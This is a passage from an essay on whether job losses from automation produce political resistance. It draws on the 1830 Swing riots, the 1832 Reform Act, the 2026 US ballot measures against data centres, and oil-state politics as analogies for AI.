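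Parishes with machines might have had more riots for some other reason, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil. Wheat was the only crop worth threshing by machine, and farmers preferred to grow it on light soil rather than heavy clay. Parishes with light soil therefore had more machines. They had no more unrest than other parishes before 1830, but clearly more riots afterwards.

The soil comparison implies six or seven extra riots for each recorded machine, against about 0.4 in the simple comparison. The higher figure is more plausible given how many machines the newspapers missed. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised one in only 36 of them. If each recorded machine represents about nine real ones, the estimate falls to less than one riot per machine.

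The link was only about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where a labourer could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed much of the common land, where poor families had kept a cow or some sheep. These two results are more tentative because the soil comparison does not work well in smaller samples. But they fit the layoff trap, where other work also softens the harm.

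### Did the riots delay the machines?

The riots probably slowed the spread of new machines in some places. The 2017 working paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that the adoption of new technology and the rate of patenting slowed for decades in the areas where people had rioted. The main text of the 2020 article does not repeat this claim, and riot areas may have differed from the rest of the country in other ways. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé also concluded, in *Captain Swing* (1969), that threshing machines did not return on the old scale and that the labourers had been more effective than the Luddites.

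Farmers may have given in because they had little to lose by giving up the machines. When a machine put labourers out of work for the winter, they claimed poor relief, and farmers paid for much of that through a local tax. Like firms in the layoff trap, each farmer bore only part of the extra tax, but that part could be large because a parish had few farmers. Once farmers also risked having their barns burned, the machine was no longer worth having. A mill owner with a power loom had much more to gain and could afford to hire guards.

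Physical disruption puts pressure directly on whoever decides to automate, and anger grows as more people lose their work. In 1830 such disruption also depended on two circumstances that may not last. The machines stood in barns within walking distance of the people they had replaced, whereas the computer that replaces a clerk may be in another country. The state also had only people to send against the rioters. Outside London, England had hardly any professional police, and the Duke of Wellington's government left the riots to local magistrates for more than two months.

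The army eventually put the riots down. Courts passed 252 death sentences, though they hanged only 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia.

Cameras and drones across a county would make it much harder to burn a barn at night. If machines could also make the arrests, the government would not need anyone willing to march against their neighbours. A government that does need such people has a reason to compromise, because they might refuse. In May 1832, during the final crisis over parliamentary reform, a cavalryman in Birmingham named Alexander Somerville helped to write letters warning that his regiment would not attack peaceful reformers. The army gave him 100 lashes, officially for refusing to mount a horse.

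### Why an elite might give up power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote mainly to avoid revolution. In their view, handing out money would not have been enough, because the poor would not have trusted elites to keep paying once the danger had passed. The vote works as a binding promise because it lets the poor set taxes themselves in later years.

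Suppose a poor person earns 10 a year, and the elite can add at most 4 through taxes and transfers. A revolution would give each poor person 12 a year, after accounting for the wealth that fighting destroys. The poor can organise a revolution only in certain years, and the elite pay only then.

| | What a poor person can expect per year | Do they revolt? |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers, with a threat one year in ten | 10.4 | yes |
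| Transfers, with a threat three years in four | 13 | no |
| The vote | 14 | no |

In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, a well-organised working class is less likely to win the vote, because the elite have to keep paying it even if it can't vote. They suggest that this is why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state early.

In years when no revolution is possible, the elite in the model grant neither votes nor transfers. Automated policing could make revolution impossible every year. The model assumes that nobody can take the vote away once it is granted, which would protect people who already have it. But in the later model by Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, owners may back a coup, and people can lose the vote.

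### Testing the theory on the 1832 Reform Act

The Great Reform Act of 1832 was the first of the laws that gradually gave British people the vote. In March 1831, the reform bill passed a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, called an election to win a larger majority. His party, the Whigs, supported reform and the Tories opposed it, so the election was in effect a referendum on the bill.

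Most of the Swing riots took place between the elections of summer 1830 and 1831. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, used this timing to test whether riots changed how people voted. They counted the riots within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the count with the share of seats that Whigs and their Radical allies won there in 1831, allowing for earlier results.

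Each extra riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the Whig share, which rose overall from 42.9% to 56.6%. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of the overall rise to the riots, but their figures (5.2 points out of 13.7) put it closer to two fifths. The riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them, and riots 50 to 75 km away had no clear effect. Voters seem to have responded to what they saw for themselves.

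The riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, so Aidt and Franck also predicted the number of riots from the walking time to Sevenoaks. This made the estimated effect of each riot about five times as large, which they consider plausible. But with an average of 9.5 riots per constituency, the larger estimate implies that without the riots the Whigs would have lost about ten points instead of gaining nearly fourteen, which is hard to believe when reform was so popular. The smaller estimate seems safer, and it still implies that the riots were important.

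The election was only one of five hurdles the bill had to clear, and Aidt and Franck do not claim that fear explains the whole reform. The Whig leaders had favoured it for years. Aidt and Franck's later paper on the one-vote majority of March 1831, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, finds that peaceful agitation, mass support and political expedience also played an important part. Automated policing would not necessarily remove those motives, because a party that expects new voters to support it has a reason to enfranchise them whether or not it fears them.

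### Concession or better policing?

Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2021), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, doubt that fear of revolution did much to bring about reform. Britain had seen many riots over the previous eighty years, but Parliament had not discussed reform more often when riots were more frequent. In the debates of 1830 to 1832, well under 10% of speeches typically mentioned disorder, while more than 20% mentioned the excessive influence of the Crown and the great landowners.

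In their account, the Whigs mainly wanted to limit the Crown's power, and doing so made a professional police force possible. Landowners had long refused one because they feared that the king's ministers would use it against them. They kept order themselves, as unpaid magistrates and volunteer cavalrymen. The Swing riots made this much more expensive, and spending on the volunteer cavalry roughly tripled in 1831. Once taxpayers elected the people who controlled the budget, a police force looked less dangerous. In 1835, Parliament required 178 towns to set one up.

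Cox and colleagues found that towns with an average number of Swing rioters nearby spent about 77% more per head on their new police than towns with none. The Reform Act should already have calmed any fear of revolution, so that fear would not predict the extra spending. They also argue that newspapers did not describe the riots as revolutionary, but this evidence is weaker because it covers only the weeks before mid-November 1830, when the riots were still building up. In February 1831, a Tory newspaper printed a letter that called Captain Swing "a Statesman of the first class" who would use the riots to bring in universal suffrage.

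The two accounts have much the same implication for people without a vote. Either the elite shared power because they feared the crowd, or they shared it with middle-class taxpayers because controlling the crowd took more men and money than landowners wanted to provide. Both reasons would be much weaker if machines could keep order cheaply.

### Who got the vote

In the towns, the Reform Act gave the vote to men who occupied property worth at least £10 a year, mostly shopkeepers, merchants and better-off craftsmen. In the counties it added tenant farmers who paid at least £50 a year in rent. Manchester, Birmingham and other industrial cities got their own members of Parliament for the first time. The electorate grew from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%.

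Farm labourers did not get the vote, and neither did most weavers and factory workers. The Act explicitly limited the new voting rights to men. It also took the vote away from enough poorer people that the electorate shrank in a third of constituencies.

This is a problem for the threat-of-revolution theory. Acemoglu and Robinson note that in their model a partial extension of the vote guarantees the poor nothing unless it makes them the majority of voters. Aidt and Franck answer that the reform was aimed at middle-class dissidents, who might otherwise have led the rioters in a real revolution. If so, the labourers' violence helped win the vote for other people, including many of the farmers whose machines they had broken. Two years later, the reformed Parliament passed a new Poor Law that tried to end relief outside the workhouse for able-bodied people.

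The Chartists, a mass movement whose supporters included many handloom weavers, then demanded the vote for all men. Parliament rejected their petitions in 1839 and 1842. Before their large meeting in London in April 1848, the government brought in troops, took control of the new electric telegraph and swore in tens of thousands of special constables, many of them from the middle class that had gained the vote in 1832. The meeting was peaceful, and the Chartists won no concessions.

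Many urban working men got the vote only in 1867, and most farm labourers only in 1884. By then real wages had been rising for decades, and employers, the army and the tax office still needed these men.

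## The American backlash against data centres in 2026

Americans who object to AI can vote, unlike the farm labourers who broke threshing machines in 1830. On midterm election day, 3 November 2026, many of these Americans voted against data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a CNBC count of 41 local measures in 10 states. The industry lost 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

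Other counts go up to 47, probably in part because people disagree about what to treat as one measure. The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026) describes votes in 18 Ohio communities, one of which, Wilmington, voted separately on four pieces of land.

### What the measures restrict

The typical Ohio measure changes a city's charter to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. AIStockWire's *Eight Ohio Towns Voted to Ban Data Centers Above 25 Megawatts* (2026) lists eight places that passed one, by margins from 60.7% in Oregon, near Toledo, to 82.45% in Granville. Meta's planned data centre in Piqua could use up to 1,400 megawatts, 56 times the limit, so the limit amounts to a ban for the largest AI companies.

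Other places voted on something different.

| Place | What voters decided | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Wilmington, Ohio | Not to rezone four parcels of land for data centres | about 80% |
| Perry, Ohio | Data centres that accept tax breaks must take out a bond to back the tax revenue they promise | over 87% |
| Joliet, Illinois | To advise the council against approving AI data centres | nearly 80% |
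| Harwood, North Dakota | Not to add an extra review for large industrial projects | about 75% |

The industry's one win was in Harwood, a town of about 940 people, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). The Joliet result, reported in Miller's *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (2026), is not binding. In Janesville, Wisconsin, developments costing more than $450 million will now need voters' approval. Granville's organisers called their ban largely symbolic because nobody had proposed a data centre there.

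In June 2026 Smartland Energy proposed a 150-megawatt gas power plant in Upper Sandusky, a city of fewer than 7,000 people in rural north-west Ohio. It planned to sell the electricity to a data centre that another company would build and run on the 100 acres next door. Angela Huffman, a sixth-generation farmer who leads a group that campaigns against corporate concentration in farming, helped to collect signatures for a ban. She said finding people to sign was harder than persuading them, because they already knew about data centres and were worried. Nearly 77% voted for the ban. Two days later Smartland thanked the community and said it respected the result and would take some time to discuss it, but it did not announce that it was dropping the project.

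Piqua, a city of about 20,000 people, approved Meta's data centre in November 2025. A year later, its voters banned data centres by two to one and removed three city commissioners who had backed the project, including the mayor. But the city had already signed development and utility agreements with Meta, and it is unclear whether the ban applies to that project.

The same difference in timing shows up elsewhere in Ohio. Vantage Data Centers dropped its plan in the city of Oregon within two days of the vote there. In Trenton, where a four-building project already had its approvals, the developer Prologis has sued the city over the new limit and kept building (Knobel, 2026, *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*). It is apparently much easier for a town to stop a data centre before it signs anything than afterwards.

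### Electricity bills, water and jobs

Voters' stated reasons were mostly local. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists data centres' demand for water and electricity, the land they use, the noise of their cooling systems and generators, and the strain on local grids. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), Jamil Davis, who organises Black voters in northern Florida, says people raised utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. The article also describes a longer fight over air pollution, because companies are more likely to put data centres in communities of colour.

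Fear of job losses is much harder to find. Betz (2026) mentions worries about AI's economic impact alongside energy bills and land use in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. Huffman said she doesn't oppose AI. She complained that developers got tax breaks while local people got little protection and no say.

National polls don't settle whether voters are more worried about AI or about the local effects of data centres. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and 56% called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. The second question doesn't separate voters who fear for their jobs from those who fear for their water supply.

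In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. A town has no practical way to stop an insurance company in another state from replacing its clerks with AI, but it can refuse to rezone a field for a data centre. Some people may therefore have voted against a data centre because it was the only part of AI on their ballot. This would explain why opposition to data centres is so much stronger than opposition to warehouses, for example. However, this is a guess, and organisers and voters mostly talked to reporters about bills, water, land and being ignored.

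A brake, as defined at the start, is a force that displacement itself produces. If people voted against data centres because of their electricity bills, the backlash would not count as a brake, since it would have happened even if AI had not replaced any workers. On the evidence so far, the backlash is mainly an obstacle to AI, like a chip shortage, though workers worried about their jobs could later take it over.

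### Texas and the path from votes to permits

State governments can affect far more construction than any town can. On 21 September, six weeks before the election, the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered the state's environmental regulator to pause environmental permits for data centres. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that the pause was to last until the state finished an audit of their energy and water use. Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, describes the order as the latest in a series of escalating steps Abbott took before the election.

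The order did not stop permitting at first. Two campaign groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after it, according to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026). The regulator then suspended the permits it had issued since the order and shut down the system that automatically accepted applications, as *Despite Abbott moratorium, Texas kept on issuing data center permits* (Sundeen, 2026) reports.

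Abbott still lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had blamed him for the speed of the build-out. She promised a moratorium that would end once Texas had new laws to protect property rights, air, water and the electricity supply. Legislators have until the middle of 2027 to agree on these laws, according to Stanciuc. Democrats who had campaigned against the build-out also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia.

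Hinojosa's moratorium would stop new permits, but Texas already has enormous sites under construction, including a 6,400-megawatt one meant mostly for the AI company Anthropic. It is more than four times the size of Meta's project in Piqua.

### How much capacity is at risk

In late November, three weeks after the midterms, the investment bank Goldman Sachs still expected a data-centre boom. Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026) reports the bank's estimate that another 52 gigawatts of capacity could come online in 2028, though Goldman said new policies after the midterms might reduce this. Earlier that month, Stanciuc reported Goldman's estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity.

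The table uses these figures to give a rough idea of the scale, assuming that 45% of the 2028 additions are in those states. It also shows each amount as building time, at a rate of 52 gigawatts a year, or one a week.

| | Gigawatts | Building time at the 2028 pace |
|---|---|---|
| Everything planned for 2028 in states likely to restrict | 23 | 23 weeks |
| One third of that | 8 | 8 weeks |
| Meta's project in Piqua | 1.4 | 10 days |
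| The plant in Upper Sandusky | 0.15 | 1 day |

The scenario in the first row is close to a worst case for the industry, because states rarely cancel projects that already have permits. The one-third in the second row is an illustration, but something of that size seems more likely than a complete stop. Even the first scenario would delay the industry by less than half a year, unless other states joined in or the restrictions lasted.

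The Chinese financial news service 财联社 reports in *美国数据中心抵制声浪愈演愈烈？* (2026) that Goldman adjusted its forecasts in October, before the election. The bank raised its estimate of American capacity at the end of 2026 by 5 gigawatts, to 64, and cut its estimate for the end of 2027 by 5, to 90, but described the outlook as basically unchanged. These forecasts imply 26 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027, so adding 52 in 2028 would double the pace despite the backlash.

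It will be hard to tell how much of any shortfall in data centre construction is due to voters. Mills (2026), in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, describes how slowly the electricity grid expands compared with demand from AI. A company that can't get a grid connection until 2029 loses little if a town refuses it a permit in 2027.

### The autumn fall in AI shares

Investors could slow the building too, since data centres need a lot of outside money. Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn. The Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on 5 November, two days after the election. That left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*.

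Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, lists worries about how companies would finance their spending, whether AI would earn enough to justify it, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction. Only the last concerns voters, and the timing suggests it was not the main one. The Nasdaq must already have been about 7% below its record before that day's fall, and most of the ballot results had been public since the day before. Chip companies' shares fell by more than 10% in October, before the election, and again in November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. But investors may have expected the election result, since Abbott's pause was already weeks old.

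Restrictions on building can also help some AI companies. If nobody can build a new data centre, the owners of existing ones can charge more, though companies that sell chips for new ones lose sales.

More importantly, investors who doubt that AI will be profitable fear that businesses won't buy enough of it, often because it replaces too little labour. If AI started replacing workers faster, those investors would be reassured and lend more. This is almost the opposite of the effect people have in mind when they expect lost wages to slow automation. A fall in share prices can therefore delay AI while its returns are disappointing, but it offers little protection once AI succeeds.

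In late November Goldman still forecast a boom, despite the fall in share prices. A longer fall could delay the largest new data centres, though, because companies that borrow to build them pay higher interest when lenders are nervous.

### What Washington and the industry did next

President Trump attacked communities that refused data centres, writing in early October that they wanted to end up backward and poor. On 20 November he called data centres a source of enormous wealth and dismissed the fear that they would raise household electricity prices, according to 财联社's *抵制声浪愈演愈烈？* (2026). He also threatened American companies with heavy taxes if they built data centres abroad.

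He was less consistent on the dangers of AI itself. In September he called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. By early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as reported in Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Later that month he told foreign leaders that his government opposed any robust regulation, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

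The midterms are expected to produce a divided government. That would make a national moratorium unlikely, but would also make it harder for Congress to override the towns. Democrats can hold hearings. Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the revolt "just the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake".

In August 2025, AI industry backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on elections. This spending probably works best on questions that voters haven't thought about, such as the wording of a liability law. It is less likely to change the minds of voters whose electricity bills have risen and whose neighbours have put up lawn signs opposing a data centre.

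The day after the vote, the industry group Infrastructure for America offered concessions instead. Its members, which include Vantage, promised to be open about their plans, to invest in the places where they build and not to drain local power and water supplies. Such offers don't always succeed. Earlier in 2026 DeForest, a suburb of Madison, Wisconsin, rejected a $12 billion project even though no developer had ever offered such wide-ranging investments and protections, according to Kertscher (2026) in *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project*.

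### Can the building go somewhere else?

A company can easily avoid a hostile town by building outside it. Ohio's local bans apply only inside a city or village, so Trenton's vote doesn't apply to Amazon's 18-building site just outside the city limits. Moving to another state takes longer because the company needs a site with enough electricity. But most states haven't restricted data centres, and a firm in Ohio can replace its clerks with software that runs in North Dakota.

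Ohio may close the first of these exits. Conserve Ohio, the group whose proposal inspired many of the local bans, wants to put a statewide 25-megawatt limit on the 2027 ballot. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, so the limit would have a good chance of passing.

If Trump carried out his threat to tax companies that build abroad, American voters would gain leverage as a side effect, because companies would find it harder to escape them by leaving the country. Opposition is also growing in Europe and Asia, though not necessarily in every country with cheap energy and no local referendums.

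The usual argument for overriding local refusals is the rivalry with China, but it has not persuaded many voters so far. They rejected data centres after years of hearing about the race, and Stanciuc cites earlier polls in which voters in Iowa and Ohio put AI safety ahead of winning it. The argument could work better on Congress and the courts, particularly if Chinese systems overtook American ones. A government that saw data centres as a matter of national survival could probably build them anyway, for example on land it already owns.

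### Would fewer data centres save jobs?

None of the 41 measures limits what employers may do with AI. Restrictions on data centres affect employers only through the price of compute, and they may change that price less than people expect.

Goldman's forecasts imply about 142 gigawatts of American capacity at the end of 2028. If the 23 gigawatts in the first row of the earlier table never got built, capacity would be 16% lower. If customers cut their use of compute by half a per cent for each 1% rise in its price, the price would have to rise by about 43% to match demand to the smaller supply. If demand were twice as responsive, the price would have to rise by about 20%. Both figures are too high if customers can use data centres abroad.

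A 43% rise in the cost of AI would save a person's job only if the AI would otherwise have cost more than about 70% as much as that person. In Citrini's crisis scenario, the agent that replaces a $15,000-a-month product manager would cost $287 a month instead of $200, and she would still lose her job.

More expensive compute saves only the jobs that AI could do slightly more cheaply than people. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies with such small advantages "so-so technologies" and worry about them most. Limiting data centres is a crude way to discourage them because it also makes useful applications more expensive, but it is not as pointless as the product manager example alone suggests.

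Scarce compute may also spare workers sudden losses of pay, because in Restrepo's model it makes computers take over work gradually. A country that built data centres more slowly might therefore have a gentler transition, unless better software made up for the missing compute. Software has improved so quickly in the past decade that this could happen.

### Voting before the jobs are gone

Opposition to data centres has come early, while there is still little sign of job losses from AI except among young workers in the most exposed occupations. Most people who voted in November still had the leverage that comes from working and paying taxes, unlike Britain's handloom weavers, who were still petitioning for the vote after their trade had collapsed.

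The towns also have leverage that doesn't depend on anyone's job. AI systems will still need land, water, power lines and permits when they can do all office work. A dockworker's vote on a zoning change counts just as much after the terminal can run without her, when threatening to strike no longer works.

Towns' power to refuse data centres has limits. A town has most of its leverage before a data centre is built, so each completed site leaves it with less. The power to refuse also depends on courts and state governments upholding it, as the lawsuit in Trenton may show. Displacement could strengthen a town's resolve by making people who lose their jobs angrier, but it could also weaken it, because a town that has lost its main employers needs a data centre's property taxes more. DeForest could turn down $12 billion partly because it is next to a state capital with plenty of other work.

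The case that the backlash is already working rests on how quickly politicians have reacted. A Republican governor stopped permits in the state at the centre of the boom before any votes were cast. In Ohio, any official who considers approving a data centre now knows what happened to Piqua's mayor. Vantage has dropped its project in Oregon, and developers are making promises about bills and water to win towns over. If many people start losing their jobs to AI, opponents will already have organisations, lists of supporters and allies in office, which they could use to demand something other than a ban on data centres.

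The case that the backlash is aimed at the wrong target is stronger, at least for people who want to protect jobs. Companies can satisfy most of voters' demands so far by paying for their own power plants, using less water and giving up tax breaks. Texas could pass good laws on all four subjects Hinojosa has named, and she could then lift the moratorium, but an insurance company in Dallas would be as free to replace its claims staff as before.

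## Oil states: governments that need little from their citizens

The towns that voted against data centres rely on state governments and courts to respect the result. State governments still get most of their money from people who work and shop. A government that sells oil can do without much of that money, and so without much of its citizens' work.

### Why taxes can give people a say

Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compares Europe's early rulers to racketeers who sold protection. Kings needed soldiers and money for their wars. They could take some of both by force, but people hid their grain, fled or rebelled, so it was often easier to make a deal. Subjects won courts of appeal, guarantees of rights and assemblies in return for taxes. Tilly adds that many newer states got their weapons from foreign patrons, sometimes in exchange for raw materials, and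 so built strong armies without making such deals at home.

Before Kuwait had oil, its rulers relied partly on money from pearl merchants, which gave the merchants leverage. Around 1910, some of the richest merchants moved to Bahrain in protest at new taxes, and the ruler, Mubarak, cancelled the taxes to get them back. Once oil money arrived, his successors no longer needed the merchants' money. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants.

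Political scientists call such a country a rentier state, one that lives mainly on income from a resource and depends little on taxing its citizens' work. Ross describes several ways in which oil money could keep rulers in power. They can tax citizens lightly, which gives citizens less reason to demand a say. They can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, and pay for more police and soldiers. Oil-driven growth may also fail to bring the education and the office or factory jobs that often precede democracy.

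*The Political Resource Curse* (Wiens, Poast and Clark, 2014) stresses that rulers have most reason to bargain with people who can move or hide their wealth. The pearl merchants could leave by boat, which gave them much more bargaining power than people who couldn't leave.

### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

Ross tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy index from 0 to 10 and controlling for income, religion and each country's earlier score. He estimated that oil lowered the score by 1.5 points in a state as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money does not go to the state.

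Oil did more damage in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people, a new field that exports $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if income per head started at $800, but by only 0.16 if it started at $8,000.

Taxes seem to explain only a small part of oil's effect on democracy. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on people, companies and sales were more democratic, but accounting for that share reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

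A more serious problem is that oil states may differ from other states in lasting ways that have nothing to do with oil. Researchers often deal with this by comparing each country only with itself over time. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, based their challenge on this kind of comparison, using data going back to 1800. They examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. In eight, democracy seemed to decline as resource income rose. In 19 the two rose together, and in 26 there was no clear pattern. They concluded there was no resource curse.

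Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data to argue that the curse began only around 1980. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it. Haber and Menaldo had found that most oil states became somewhat more democratic, but had not compared them with states without oil, which changed much more.

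The size of the effect is uncertain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per head lowers a country's score on a 100-point democracy scale by one point over five years if the oil curse began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Andersen and Ross also say they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause.

Wiens and colleagues tested whether oil and mineral income changed a country's chance of being a democracy, using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. They compared countries with one another as well as with themselves over time, because using only changes within each country would have excluded the 83 that were always autocracies or always democracies. Suppose an autocracy has a 5% chance of being a democracy next year. If its dependence on resources rises by a tenth, that chance falls to 4.85% in a country like Egypt and to 4.4% in one like Saudi Arabia. If the rise is permanent,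 the chance in the Saudi case falls to 2.3% after ten years.

Wiens and colleagues found no effect of resource dependence on the survival of existing democracies. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about democracies that rely mostly on resource income, because every country in the study's most dependent group, where resources averaged at least a quarter of output, was an autocracy.

Waldner and Smith raise a newer objection in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*. Some small Gulf monarchies may be separate countries only because they had oil, so there are more oil-rich autocracies than there would otherwise be. After correcting for this, Waldner and Smith find that oil has a negligible effect on how long autocracies last. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross had called the evidence for such an effect robust. Brooks and Kurtz suggest in *Oil “Rents” and Political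 Development* that researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade earlier.

Since about 1980, oil money has probably helped some autocrats stay in power, most clearly in the Middle East. There is little evidence that it brings down established democracies.

### Kuwait and Norway

| | Kuwait | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas as a share of government revenue | about 90% | about 30% |
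| Income tax on wages | none | yes |
| Public employment | about four fifths of citizens with jobs | about three tenths of all workers |
| Main benefits | state jobs, free health care, housing loans, cheap electricity | health care, education, pensions and unemployment pay |
| Institutions before oil | a ruling family that consulted merchants | a constitution from 1814 and votes for all adults from 1913 |
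| Political rights | the emir suspended parliament in 2024 | competitive elections |

Kuwaiti citizens make up only about a third of their country's population. Foreigners, who cannot vote and need permission to stay, fill nearly all private-sector jobs. The government doesn't need most citizens' labour or taxes, yet it pays them well. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) and more than a year of free basic food, officially to mark national anniversaries.

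For decades, Kuwait's elected parliament was the most powerful in the Gulf and could question ministers and block laws. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, but public salaries continued. Within about a year, the government had also revoked the citizenship of more than 30,000 people, which can end any income that depends on being a citizen. Most of them were women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage.

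Citizens of other oil states have done much worse. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on how AI could change what states need from people, quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 a head from resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had its own autocrat, in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that autocrats share oil money when they fear a revolt.

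Norway found its first large oil field in 1969, when it already had honest courts, a capable civil service and a critical press. The state takes 78% of oil companies' profits and invests its oil income abroad through a fund. Drago and Laine put the fund at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. Under a rule parliament adopted in 2001, governments should spend only about what the fund is expected to earn, now 3% a year.

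Strong institutions clearly helped Norway, but its government still needs its citizens, so it does not show what happens when a democratic state stops needing them. Because of the spending rule, ordinary taxes still fund most public services, and Norwegians have to work to pay those taxes. Voters and politicians chose to keep this arrangement when they could have cut taxes much further. After AI had replaced most workers, a country could still set up a fund like Norway's, but it could not rely on workers' taxes as Norway does.

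### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine argue that AI could put governments and companies in the position of an oil state, with little to gain from paying for schools or good wages once machines do the work. They call this the "intelligence curse".

They suggest looking at where governments get their money. Company taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies grew towards the Saudi share, the curse would be taking hold. They expect it to be worse than the oil version because AI doesn't run out, and because AI could replace the people an oil state still needs for its offices and army, a point Kulveit and colleagues also stress.

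AI income would be harder for most governments to capture than oil income. Norway can take 78% of oil profits because an oil field cannot be moved. An AI company can train its systems in one country, run them in a second and report its profits in a third. This mobility makes it harder for a government to become a rentier state, but it doesn't give workers any more say. If rulers bargain with whoever can take their wealth elsewhere, AI companies would get the concessions that Kuwait's merchants once got.

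Many countries may have no large AI company of their own. They would resemble the oil producers of the 1950s, when foreign companies took much of the profit and, on Andersen and Ross's evidence, oil did not hold back democracy. But their governments would still lose the taxes on workers' wages, and unlike the governments that seized oil wells in the 1970s, they could not seize an AI system that runs abroad. The danger of a true rentier state is therefore greatest in the few countries where the leading AI companies are based, above all the United States and China.

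The record of democracies with oil offers some reassurance about the United States, which is also a democracy. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions after human-level AI as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. That seems reasonable, but the judgment that collapse is unlikely rests on countries such as Norway, Canada and Britain, whose governments still needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

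### When lost jobs cost the government money

Most rich countries are still a long way from being rentier states, and this could slow automation. In the 2024 fiscal year, the American federal government got 49% of its revenue from personal income tax and 35% from payroll taxes. Some of the income tax falls on dividends and business profits, so probably about two thirds of federal revenue came from work. In Germany, income tax and social contributions bring in roughly 65% of all tax revenue, including some that does not come from wages. A government that relies on taxing work loses revenue when people lose their jobs, which gives it a reason to protect those jobs.

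In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) estimate that workers in the European Union pay an average tax of 37.0% on their wages, while owners pay 19.6% on capital income. If €100 of income moves from wages to capital, the government loses €17.40 of the €37 it collected before. Revenue would stay the same if automation created €189 of capital income for every €100 of lost wages.

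The model has a market sector, which sells to customers, and a public sector, which provides services such as schools and hospitals. Machines start out doing 54% of the tasks in the market sector and 22% in the public sector. In the main scenario, AI lets machines take over another 5% of all market-sector tasks and 2.5% of all public-sector tasks, at first cutting the cost of each task they take over by a fifth. The economy grows by 12%, everyone who loses a task finds other work, and wages rise by 2.8%.

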